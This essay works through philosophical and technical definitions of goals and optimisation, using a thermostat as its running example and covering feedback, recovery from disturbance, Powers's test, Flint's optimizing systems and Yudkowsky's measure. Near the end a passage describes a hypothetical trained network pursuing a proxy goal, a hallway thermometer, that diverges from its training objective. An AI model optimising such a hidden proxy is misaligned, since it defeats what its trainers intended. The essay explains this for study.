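In the thermostat, the signal is the bending of the strip. To test for feedback, an experimenter has to remove this signal but still supply heat. Cutting the wire to the heater would prove very little, because the room would also go cold if the wire came from a timer. Instead, the experimenter could record when the heater switches on and off during a 30°F day, then disconnect the strip and replay the recording. If the next day is also 30°F, the room stays at about 70°F and disconnecting the strip seems to have made no difference. If the next day is 0°F, the room falls to about 50°F in ten hours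 and eventually to about 40°F. So the weather also has to change. In a house where a timer controls the heater, replaying a recording makes no difference in any weather, because the heater's switching never depended on the temperature.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which signal to cut. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that psychologists had misidentified the signals when applying the control model, and counted this among four blunders that had held back their field. Nahas describes an imaginary creature, invented by the philosopher Edwin Holt in 1915, whose signals would be easy to misidentify. A light-sensitive spot on each side drives a fin on the opposite side, so the creature swims towards a light and straightens out whenever it veers off. No single nerve carries the error, which exists only as a difference between the two sides. If someone covers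 one spot, the creature swims in circles.

This test is looser than the 1943 definition because the signal only has to carry information about the result. The route program has no target length, so strictly speaking it has no error. But it passes the test, because the routes stop getting shorter if someone replaces its comparison of lengths with a coin toss.

Evolution is a harder case for the view that every optimisation process has a goal. In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk (1981) defends the negative-feedback account of purpose against Taylor, but denies that evolution is a feedback system or a teleological process.

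The test fails for a frog catching a fly. Once the frog has begun its strike, cutting the signals from its eyes does not change the strike, yet Rosenblueth and colleagues class it as purposeful. They are not quite consistent, since they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that they meant only that a signal from the target must trigger the action. That reading would count the frog's strike as purposeful, but it would also count the action of a mousetrap, which stores energy in a spring and snaps when a mouse touches it.

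The test works better if it starts earlier. If someone blindfolds the frog before it aims, the strike no longer goes where the fly is. The mousetrap doesn't aim, and neither does the machine that can't sense light, because a person aimed it. Under this version of the test, the machine no longer counts as purposeful, although Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it was.

Feedback also occurs in things that hardly anyone would say have a goal, such as a cooling cup of coffee. The cup fits Taylor's wording and even counts as active, because the heat was stored in it. Iced coffee in the same room would be passive, because its heat comes from outside. We could exclude the cup on the ground that it has no separate signal to cut.

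But that won't exclude an amplifier. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention amplifiers only as an example of positive feedback, which adds to the input and doesn't correct it. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a negative-feedback amplifier that Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out in 1927 for undersea telephone cables. Its vacuum tubes had to last perhaps twenty years on the ocean floor, and they grew weaker every year. Black used far more amplification than the cable needed and threw most of it away through feedback. If the tubes alone multiply the signal by A, and the circuit subtracts a fraction β of the output from the input, the overall amplification is:

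A / (1 + Aβ)

With A at 100,000 and β at 0.01, the amplification with feedback is 99.9. If the tubes age and A halves, it falls to 99.8. If someone cuts the feedback, the amplification rises to A, and it then halves if A does.

The amplifier has its own power supply and a separate error signal, and cutting that signal ruins its output. If the thermostat has a goal, it is hard to say why the amplifier does not. The thermostat acts on a room outside itself, while the amplifier corrects only its own output. But a cruise control corrects only the speed of the car it is part of, and most people who think the thermostat has a goal would say the same of the cruise control.

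## Defining a goal by recovery from disturbance

The feedback definition has trouble with the amplifier because it requires only a certain kind of loop. Under another family of definitions, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite interference, whether or not it has such a loop. The thermostat qualifies because, on a 30°F day, the room ends up at about 70°F whether it starts at 50°F or 90°F, and it stays there when someone opens a window. The route program also qualifies.

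Some systems without feedback also qualify, but only for some disturbances. Suppose someone replaces a house's thermostat with a controller that reads a thermometer on the outside wall and runs the heater 40% of the time when it is 30°F outside, 70% of the time when it is 0°F, and so on. Nothing measures the temperature of the room, but the room stays at 70°F in any weather between −30°F and 70°F. If an open window then doubles the rate of heat loss on a 30°F day, the room falls to 50°F. This house recovers from changes in the weather but not from open windows, so saying that a system recovers means little unless we specify the disturbance.

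### Matching the response to the disturbance

Gerd Sommerhoff worked out an early and detailed version of this definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Wallenmaier's philosophy thesis, *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function* (1973), quotes it in full and treats it as the basis of later accounts. For example, hot weather tends to warm the inside of the body, but it also makes the body sweat more. The sweating offsets the warming closely enough that the internal temperature stays normal.

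Sommerhoff called this kind of match "directive correlation". The definition has three parts:

1. Some earlier condition, such as the weather, affects both the response and the circumstances that the response has to deal with, so both vary when it varies.
2. Within a certain range, each response occurs together with the circumstances that it suits, and the pair produces the outcome.
3. If responses and circumstances paired up in any other way, they would not produce the outcome.

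In the example house, the outcome is a room at 70°F, the circumstances are how fast the house loses heat at that temperature, and the response is how fast the heater replaces it. Both rates are 2°F an hour when it is 50°F outside and 7°F an hour when it is 0°F outside. The room would end up at 120°F if the heater supplied 7°F an hour when it was 50°F outside, and at 20°F if it supplied only 2°F an hour when it was 0°F outside.

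The timer doesn't satisfy the definition, because it behaves the same way in all weather. The controller with the outdoor thermometer does, provided that only the weather varies.

Wallenmaier complains that Sommerhoff's definition is too strict because it covers only systems that work perfectly. The body sends many of its signals through hormones in the blood, which usually, but not always, reach their targets. A thermostat whose contact stuck once a winter would also fail the definition. Wallenmaier's own account uses information theory to make self-regulation a matter of degree.

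The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed two marks of goal-directed behaviour in 1953. As Salmon explains in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a system has plasticity if it has more than one way of reaching the goal, like a rat that tries another route through a maze when the usual one is blocked. It has variancy if it reaches the goal under many different conditions, like a homing torpedo that hits a ship in rough or calm seas and whichever way the ship turns. The thermostat has variancy but not plasticity, because it has only one heater. If it switched on a second heater when the first one broke, it would have some plasticity too.

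The philosopher Ernest Nagel used "plasticity" more loosely. In his 1977 account, which Bedau summarises in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to anything that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's main example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on how much water the blood contains. The thermostat is both plastic and persistent by these standards.

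Nagel's earlier version, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), expressed "within limits" by restricting each variable to the values that the parts of the system can physically take. For each outdoor temperature from −30°F to 70°F, exactly one amount of heating keeps the example house at 70°F, and the thermostat supplies it. At −50°F, the heater cannot produce enough heat.

### A ball in a bowl

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It ends up at the bottom from anywhere on the inside, and rolls back if someone knocks it. Nagel didn't want to count it as goal-directed. Bedau reports that Nagel thought that if such cases counted, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium, and would no longer distinguish anything.

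So Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added a condition that the variables controlling the system be independent of each other. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure but explains that Nagel wanted it to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the other at the same moment. The marble's height on the side of the bowl, together with the slope and the law of gravity, fixes the force that pulls it back. But no law of physics requires a heater to be on when a room is at 60°F. If someone disconnects the thermostat, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature.

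The difficulty is in saying which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several answers, mostly on pendulums, which come to rest at the lowest point for much the same reason as the marble:

- If a system only needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the temperature of the air.
- Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber band, but not a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
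- If the restoring forces also have to be coordinated, the magnet no longer qualifies, but neither do the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the same blood.
- If the restoring forces have to be independent of the disturbing ones, working thermostats fail, because the heat they supply matches the heat the house loses.

Nagel replied to the last of these problems by making an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weighted arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the arms from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the match between them comes from how the machine is put together. Bedau answered that a marble in a bowl is similar. If someone cuts off the bowl's sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so the match between push and pull also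 depends on how that system is put together.

Nagel's condition also makes having a goal depend on what scientists know, because variables count as independent only if no known law connects them. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, says that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had made a similar observation in 1961, noting that people before Newton thought falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and that physics later reclassified them. But Newton's explanation didn't change the stones. If physicists counted the relation between a governor's arms and its engine as a law of nature, the governor would, by Nagel's account, stop being goal-directed, even though it would still regulate the engine as before.

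Bedau concludes that no condition on forces and variables will define goal-directedness, and that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits no one. If some creature had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move just as before but would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau's condition classifies many examples sensibly, but it makes a thermostat's goal depend on whether anyone benefits from the heat, and in an abandoned house nobody does. Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough if someone believed or intended the behaviour to be of value. That would cover the abandoned house, but it brings back mental terms.

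### Missing goals and multiple goals

Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) makes two objections to behavioural definitions. One is that a system can have a goal even when the thing it is after does not exist. Scheffler's example is a cat at an empty mousehole, and Okasha's is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon can't reach the stream from any starting point, so under a definition based on actual arrivals, it has no goal.

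Replying that the salmon would reach the stream if the stream were still there strengthens Scheffler's other objection, that the same behaviour can fit many goals. The cat would catch a mouse if one came out of the hole, but it might also catch a small bird. If we count successes that would have happened in other circumstances, we have to decide which circumstances are relevant, and we may be tempted to choose them by asking what the cat wants.

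On a −50°F day, a room with a thermostat set to 70°F settles at 50°F from any starting temperature, and it returns to 50°F after someone lights a fire for an evening. Judged by recovery alone, the goal would be 50°F. Bedau makes this point about malfunctioning systems in general, which tend to reach the wrong state from different starting points (plasticity) and return to it after disturbances (persistence). But if the outdoor temperature rises by 10°F from −50°F, the room also warms by 10°F, whereas the room stays at 70°F when the outdoor temperature is anywhere between −30°F and 70°F. So we could define the goal as the outcome that stays the same across the widest range of disturbances.

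That definition still allows too many goals. When the air in the house stays at 70°F, the furniture, the water in a vase and the metal strip also stay at 70°F, and a steel door frame stays the same length. All of these recover together after a disturbance, but at most one of them is the goal.

Okasha adds that people often fail to recover from disturbance. Someone may start learning the piano, give up after one bad lesson and take up chess. That person briefly had the goal of learning the piano but showed neither persistence nor plasticity. A defender of the recovery definition could say that the goal was weak. Okasha prefers to stop relying on behaviour and look for an inner state that represents the goal.

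### Testing for the controlled variable

Powers, who thought that behaviour exists to control what an organism senses, had a more practical answer to the problem of multiple goals. The answer is an experiment, which Powers called the test for the controlled quantity. It amounts to the following procedure:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance.
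3. Measure how much it actually changes. If it changes about as much as expected, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, keep the guess for now.
4. Think of another variable that usually changes along with this one, and find a disturbance that separates them. Revise the guess if necessary.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and check that control disappears.

In one of Powers's experiments, a volunteer watched four cursors move up and down on a screen. A separate random disturbance pushed each cursor, and a single handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The volunteer picked one cursor and held it steady. Powers then compared how much each cursor varied with how much it would have varied if the handle's movements were unrelated to the disturbance. The score was 0 if the two matched and negative if the cursor was steadier than expected. The controlled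 cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to 0 in ten-minute runs. The volunteer lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered with cardboard, but not when the others were covered.

The same procedure works on the thermostat. Suppose it is initially 30°F outside, so the heater runs 40% of the time. The table shows three disturbances: the outdoor temperature falls to 0°F, a small lamp warms the air around the thermostat by 5°F but hardly affects the rest of the house, and a magnet bends the metal strip as much as 3°F of warming would.

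| Guess | Disturbance | Expected without control | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the heater runs | Cold weather | Stays at 40% | Rises to 70% |
| Temperature of the house | Cold weather | Falls to 40°F | Stays near 70°F |
| Temperature of the house | Lamp | Stays near 70°F | Falls to 65°F |
| Air temperature at the thermostat | Lamp | Rises to 75°F | Stays near 70°F |
| Air temperature at the thermostat | Magnet | Stays near 70°F | Falls to 67°F |
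| Curve of the metal strip | Magnet | Strip stays bent further | Strip returns to its usual curve |

The cold weather rules out fuel use, the lamp rules out the temperature of the house and the magnet rules out the temperature of the air. That leaves the curve of a metal strip. As a last step, someone could seal the thermostat in a box that stays at 65°F. The strip would stay bent however warm the house became, and the heater would never turn off.

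We can predict a thermostat's behavior better if we define its goal as keeping a piece of metal at a certain curve than if we define it as keeping the house at 70°F. Someone who uses the second definition will be wrong about the lamp and the magnet. The owner of the house may still find the first definition disappointing, because people buy thermostats to control the temperature of their homes.

The test can also separate what a system controls from the benefit of controlling it. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton swim up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Either way, an artificial light would move the plankton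 even where moving brought them no benefit.

A more serious limitation is that the tester has to think of the right variable. Powers also asked volunteers to hold some other feature of the display constant, without specifying which. Some kept two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down the screen. A tester who checked each cursor separately could easily conclude that these volunteers weren't controlling anything. Powers counts sixteen features that a volunteer could hold constant with the one handle, on a display with only four moving parts.

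The test also has to stay within the range of conditions the system can handle. On the −50°F day, a 10°F rise outside raises the room temperature by 10°F, just as it would without a thermostat.

The test comes close to excluding the marble, as Nagel wanted. Both the marble and the thermostat recover from a single knock, but they respond differently to a lasting disturbance. If someone tilts the bowl and keeps it tilted, the marble moves to the new lowest point and stays there, whereas the thermostat brings the temperature at the strip back to 70°F and holds it there for as long as the cold weather lasts. The house with the broken heater also fails the test, because it stays warm instead of cooling back down if someone keeps a fire going.

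But some equally simple things resist lasting disturbances. A kilogram of ice in a kilogram of water, stirred and heated at 50 watts, stays at about 32°F for nearly two hours, until the ice has melted. The same amount of heat would warm two kilograms of liquid water by about 72°F. Only the last step of the test excludes the ice water, because it has no sensor to block.

### Basins and targets

Armstrong's footnote gives a very short version of the same idea, in which having goals means reaching "similar outcomes from very different starting positions". A robot that makes ice cream whatever happens around it presumably has ice cream as a goal. The footnote doesn't mention interference along the way, and it sets no time limit on reaching the outcome. All animals eventually die, whatever their starting positions, so the definition would count death as their goal, which it usually isn't.

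In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system more fully, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. A configuration is a complete physical arrangement of the system. The larger set is called the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

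For Flint, the system includes both the thing that does the optimising and the thing it acts on. The thermostat, heater, fuel and house together are therefore an optimising system, but the thermostat alone is not. The system's target set contains the configurations in which the room is between 69°F and 71°F. Its basin includes configurations in which the room is at many other temperatures, as long as the equipment works and the weather isn't too cold.

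The target set has to be smaller than the basin, which excludes things that merely stay as they are, such as a bottle cap keeping water in a bottle. It also excludes a satellite, which follows a new orbit when nudged and has no tendency to return to the old one. Moving billiard balls are excluded for a different reason, since shifting one slightly can change where they all come to rest.

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions.

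**Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. The example house can cope with 0°F weather, and on a 30°F day it can cope with a window that doubles the rate of heat loss. It can't cope with both at once, because the heater would have to run 140% of the time, so the room falls to 50°F. Testing disturbances one at a time can make a system look more robust than it is.

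**Duality** is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part it acts on. The house divides fairly clearly into the heating equipment and the air. A tree doesn't, although it grows towards its full size from a seed or even a stump.

**Retargetability** is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target that it reaches equally well. Turning the thermostat's dial does this. But giving a tree leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once, and changing the target of a ball in a valley would require reshaping the valley.

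The definition needs a time limit, for the same reason that Armstrong's does. If we seal up any of these systems and wait long enough, the fuel runs out and everything decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or specifying a period. With a specified period, the example house might have a target for this winter but not for the next thousand years.

A review published with Flint's essay objects that the part about disturbances is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system will by definition still reach the target. This seems right, given that Flint puts everything relevant inside the system, so that cold weather, for example, is part of the starting configuration. But treating disturbances this way hides the difference between a knock and a lasting push, which separated the marble from the thermostat in Powers's test.

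### A program that finds a square root

Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly changes it so as to reduce (x² − 2)². This quantity is 0 when x² is exactly 2, and positive otherwise. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and the program moves x in the downhill direction:

new x = x − step size × 4x(x² − 2)

Flint uses a step size of 0.001, but with 0.05 the program gets close to the square root of 2, about 1.414, in a few steps. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so x rises by 0.2 to 1.2. There the slope is about −2.69, so x rises to about 1.334. The next two values are 1.393 and 1.410.

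If someone overwrites x with 2 while the program is running, the next value is 1.2 and the program continues as before. Flint points out that this is unusual, because most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using.

Flint also says that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", which is too strong. If someone overwrites x with −1, the next values are −1.2 and −1.334, and the program ends up at minus the square root of 2. If someone overwrites x with 0, the slope is 0, and because the program stops when the slope is close enough to 0, it returns 0.

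If the starting guess is too far from zero, the program moves further and further from the roots. From x = 4 it goes to −7.2, then to about 65, then to about −54,000. With a step size of 0.05, this happens to any guess above about 3.46 or below about −3.46. With Flint's own step size, the limits are about 22.4 and −22.4. Between the limits, a positive guess can still lead to the negative root. From x = 3, for example, the next value is −1.2.

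None of this refutes the definition. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a finite extent, and allows the target set to have more than one member. If we put both roots in the target set, the basin contains every number between the limits except 0 and a scattering of numbers that lead to it, such as the square root of 7.

The experiment does change the description of the goal. The program's author wanted the positive square root of 2, but the program goes to whichever root its current guess leads to. So it is more accurate to say that its goal is to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. Even that doesn't fit when the program stops at 0, where the quantity is 4, so the goal helps predict the program's behaviour only for someone who also knows the shape of the basin.

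The route program has a similar weakness. If someone shuffles the stops halfway through, it still finds a short route, though probably a different one. But if it stores the length of its current route and someone changes that number to 0, it rejects every later swap, because no new route can be shorter than 0.

### Whether the ball counts

Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, whereas Nagel excluded essentially the same case. Flint builds a more impressive system by adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball on its own stops there, but a good enough robot lifts it over. The robot makes the system more robust in most ways but more fragile in others, since a single altered bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. On this view, no sharp line separates the ball from the robot.

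Counting the ball as having a goal avoids the trouble Nagel had with independent variables, and it doesn't make goals depend on which laws physicists have discovered. But saying that a system has a goal then conveys very little, since the house with the broken heater and the cooling coffee have goals too. According to the review published with Flint's essay, bacteria, runaway global warming and an expanding bubble of vacuum would also count as optimising, although they are very different dangers from AI and call for different solutions.

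Flint could answer that the degree of robustness matters, and that the ball is much less robust than the robot. This answer helps with extreme cases, but it is less helpful when one system withstands many small disturbances and another withstands one large one, because the essay gives no way to add up different kinds of disturbance.

Excluding the ball in a bowl keeps "goal" closer to its ordinary meaning, but requires a condition that the ball fails to meet. Retargetability, meaning that a small change to the system makes it settle in a different state, may be a better condition than independence. As Bedau said, slicing the sides off a bowl destroys the match between disturbance and response, just as unhitching a governor does. But a small adjustment to a governor makes the engine settle at a different speed, while no comparably small change makes the ball settle elsewhere in the bowl.

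Requiring retargetability would also have drawbacks. It would count against calling trees goal-directed, and perhaps also the kidneys and muscles that Nagel used as a model. It also wouldn't exclude the undersea cable's amplifier. If an engineer changes one component so that the circuit feeds back 0.02 of the output instead of 0.01, the amplification settles at about 50 instead of about 100, and the circuit holds the new value just as well.

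Neither choice supports the claim that every optimisation process has a goal. Flint describes an optimisation algorithm as a program that outputs a solution to an optimisation problem, and some programs do this without searching or correcting anything. To find the value of x that makes x² − 6x + 10 smallest, a program can divide 6 by 2 and print 3. If someone overwrites the 3 with a 5 before it is printed, the program prints 5. The program always gives the best answer if nobody interferes, but it doesn't recover from interference, so it is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition, while a ball in a valley is. Sommerhoff's definition does cover the program, because its answer changes to match when someone gives it a different problem of the same kind.

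## Measuring how unlikely the result is, and finding whose goal it is

The program that prints 3 can't recover from interference, but it does reach an answer that someone choosing numbers at random would almost never hit. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by this kind of improbability in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The method is to rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the result:

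score in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

Landing in the best half of the outcomes scores at least 1 bit, landing in the best quarter at least 2 bits, and so on. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization*, an essay from a few weeks earlier, is a one-in-a-million target, which takes 20 bits to hit.

### Scoring the thermostat

Suppose a thermostat set to 70°F lets the room drift by up to 2°F, so the room is always at one of five whole-degree temperatures, from 68°F to 72°F. If the room could have been at any of 100 temperatures, from 1°F to 100°F, then even at its worst the thermostat keeps it within 5 of those 100, which scores 4.3 bits.

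The figure of 100 was only a guess. Yudkowsky wants the baseline to describe what would happen without optimisation, and it isn't obvious what that means for a house. One option is to replace the thermostat with the timer that runs the heater for 40% of every hour, which keeps the room 40°F warmer than the air outside. If the outdoor temperature ranges evenly from 11°F to 50°F over a winter, the room ranges from 51°F to 90°F. That leaves only 40 possible temperatures, so hitting the same five scores 3 bits. Another option is to remove the heater as well. The room then never gets above 50°F, so it can't be between 68°F and 72°F, and the thermostat's score is infinite. The score changes with the baseline even though the thermostat does the same thing in all three calculations.

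We also have to supply the ranking, and the calculation assumed that temperatures closer to 70°F are better. If warmer is always better, a room at 70°F scores 1.7 bits on the scale of 100 temperatures, because 31 of them are at least as warm. If colder is better, it scores 0.5 bits. So we need to know the goal before we can calculate the score. Yudkowsky suggests inferring the ranking from some of the evidence and testing it on the rest, provided that mentioning a goal shortens the description of what happens.

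A single outcome can also score well by luck. On a 30°F day, the timer holds the room at exactly 70°F and scores 6.6 bits on the scale of 100, more than the thermostat. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, deals with this by averaging over all the outcomes that an action might produce. With the timer as the baseline, the thermostat averages about 3.8 bits over the winter if it spends equal time at each of its five temperatures. The timer averages about 1.3 bits, even though it can't do better than itself, because every outcome except the worst gets a positive score. An average above zero therefore isn't enough to show that any optimisation took place.

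### Attempts to improve the measure

A ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Intuitively, reaching the second best of three outcomes is more impressive if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to capture this with a utility function. It calculates how much better than the worst outcome the baseline is expected to do, and then what share of that gain comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

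But the score then depends on which outcome is worst, even if that outcome never happens. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 70°F or 50°F by default, with utilities of 1 and 0. Reaching 70°F scores 0 bits, because all of the expected benefit comes from that outcome. Adding a burnt-down house to the list of outcomes, with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, raises the score to about 1 bit. The review also considers equating extra bits with extra expected utility, a method based on work by John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. But measuring utility in tenths of a degree instead of whole degrees then makes the same thermostat's score ten times as high.

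Doing without utilities is difficult when outcomes depend on chance. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine which of two gambles is better. Suppose one thermostat keeps the room at 70°F half the time and 65°F the other half, while another keeps it at 67°F all the time. The first is better when judged by average distance from 70°F (2.5°F instead of 3°F), but the second is better when judged by average squared distance (9 instead of 12.5). Both measures rank the individual temperatures in the same order.

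The essay suggests fixing this by choosing a reference agent, such as one that does nothing, and measuring how improbable each outcome would be if that agent were in charge. This turns the ranking into numbers that can be averaged. It also turns the problem into one of maximising a reward, which makes the author doubt whether the ranking alone was much use. Someone still has to choose the reference agent, and for the thermostat it could be a timer or a cold house.

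*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) avoids the difficulty by taking both the baseline and the values as given. It treats optimising power as a setting that shifts probability towards higher-valued states. At 0, the baseline is unchanged. At 1, the better states in its example become more likely, and at 10 only the best one does. This is useful for studying what happens when somebody optimises a slightly wrong target very hard, but it can't be used to discover a given system's target.

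None of these measures accounts for how hard an outcome was to bring about. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first gets a vastly higher score. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in *Optimization*, which suggests dividing the score by the resources used to measure intelligence. Evolution does badly by that standard because it needs millions of species and a very long time to do what engineers can do much faster.

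### The bottle cap and the liver

An object can also be in a very improbable state without having done anything to get there. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would make as good a car, so the Corolla scores extremely well, but its designers did the optimising.

In 2018, the AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples that are harder to dismiss, because the objects continue to affect the outcome. One is a bottle cap, which keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. Suppose a one-litre bottle stands in a room 32,000 times its volume, and the baseline is that each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room. Each molecule that stays in the bottle then adds about 15 bits. A litre of water has about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the total is roughly 5 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with 4.3 for the thermostat.

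Filan's other counterexample is a human liver. If it stopped working, its owner would be unable to earn money, and it's hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the owner's bank balance. But few people would say the liver is trying to make its owner rich. This is the harder case because Yudkowsky's condition about shorter descriptions probably excludes the cap, which is easy to describe as a rigid lid, but may not exclude a liver, which is harder to describe.

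Flint answers both in *The ground of optimization*. The bottle cap doesn't count as an optimiser because the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule put outside the bottle has no tendency to go back. On the liver, Flint agrees that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system with a high bank balance as its target. But the question of which part does the optimising may have no answer. We don't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, and we don't call a fuel pump the true source of a car's motion just because the car won't move without it.

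The answer about the cap is convincing, but the one about the liver involves a bigger concession than necessary. Even if no single part does the optimising, we can often find out which part sets the target by swapping parts. If a surgeon replaces the liver with a healthy one from a donor who had no wish to be rich, the patient will presumably go on trying to make money. In the example house, replacing the heater with another of the same size leaves the room at 70°F, but replacing the thermostat with one set to 60°F brings the room to 60°F. So we can reasonably say that the 70°F goal belongs to the thermostat in a way that the goal of getting rich doesn't belong to the liver. The test would be hard to apply to a tree, where every cell has a copy of the genes.

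Filan wanted a stricter definition, one that someone could check by reading a program's code without running it. Part of the point of detecting optimisation is to avoid running dangerous optimisers by accident. Looking back later, Filan knew of no definition that did this and also dealt with the counterexamples. *Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research wiki, also states that no formal definition has won acceptance, and it still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. It allows a simple system that settles into a stable state to count as an optimiser, though a boring one.

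### Makers and what they make

The Corolla and the liver raise the question of whose goal an outcome serves. People designed the car and natural selection shaped the liver, but a maker's goal can differ from the goal, if any, of the thing it makes.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a test that separates the two. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat's wiring alone. When the room falls to 69°F, the thermostat switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder, so the cooler never goes off. If the cooler removed heat as fast as the heater had supplied it, the example house would head for −70°F on a 30°F day. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have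 wired the contact the other way round if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

This seems right about where the thermostat's abilities came from, but it would be a mistake to attribute the designers' goal to the thermostat. The designers may have wanted to sell thermostats, and if customers had preferred a device that only looked reliable, they might have built one. Failing the test also doesn't show that the thermostat has no goal in the broad sense, since it still corrects for cold weather and open windows.

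Some authors put more weight on where a goal comes from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats the set point as a minimal mandate given to the thermostat by someone else, making it a "delegated system". *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain a stable or recurring pattern, but that the norms behind these patterns have different origins. Those differences may well matter for agency, but they matter less for predicting the room temperature, since a thermostat set to 70°F will hold the house there until the fuel runs out, even if the owner never returns.

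The distinction also affects the score for Deep Blue. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that the engineers had to build the program only once, whereas the program has to search afresh in every game. Suppose a player making random moves would do as well as Deep Blue in only one game in a million. Each game is then worth 20 bits, and ten games are worth 200 because the scores of independent outcomes add up. Someone scoring the engineers would count the writing of the program once, however many games it played.

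We need to separate the goals of natural selection from those of animals in the same way. In Wright's example, the plankton's goal is constant light, whatever benefit led natural selection to favour it. Flint similarly argues that natural selection explains why there are trees, but doesn't make a particular tree grow back after someone cuts it down. Natural selection also may not always have a goal. *Optimization* describes a case in which one version of a gene beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A population cycling through these versions isn't moving up any consistent ranking.

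The distinction matters most in AI for neural networks, because engineers write the training algorithm, not the network's policy. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network so that it scores better on some measure. Suppose a network controls the heater in the example house, and its training score is minus the distance between the room's temperature and 70°F. The training algorithm pushes towards a room at 70°F, but it may produce a network that works only as a timer. If every training day is 30°F outside, a network that simply runs the heater 40% of the time will score very well, but on a 0°F day the room will settle at 40°F.

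A network could also end up with a goal of its own that differs from the training goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. Its "mesa-objective", the goal it optimises for, depends entirely on how it works inside and need not match the "base objective" that the training algorithm used. For example, a network might search through heating schedules and pick the one it predicts will bring a hallway thermometer closest to 70°F, although its trainers measured the living room. Nobody will notice as long as the hallway and living room are equally warm. If someone then puts a lamp next to the hallway thermometer, the network will choose schedules with less heating, and the living room will get cold.

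Kenton and colleagues' test usually identifies the training process, rather than the trained network, as the agent. If the heater becomes a cooler and training starts again, the algorithm will find a different policy, whereas a network that no longer learns will generally carry on as before. But a language model with fixed parameters may read in its instructions that the heater now cools the room, and leave it off. That model adapts without retraining, so having fixed parameters doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

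### Fixing the boundary first

This suggests that an observer should decide which physical parts belong to a system, and over what period to watch it, before asking what its goal is. The observer should then treat everything outside the system as a possible source of disturbances. Kenton and colleagues also advise describing the system only with variables that someone knows how to measure and change.

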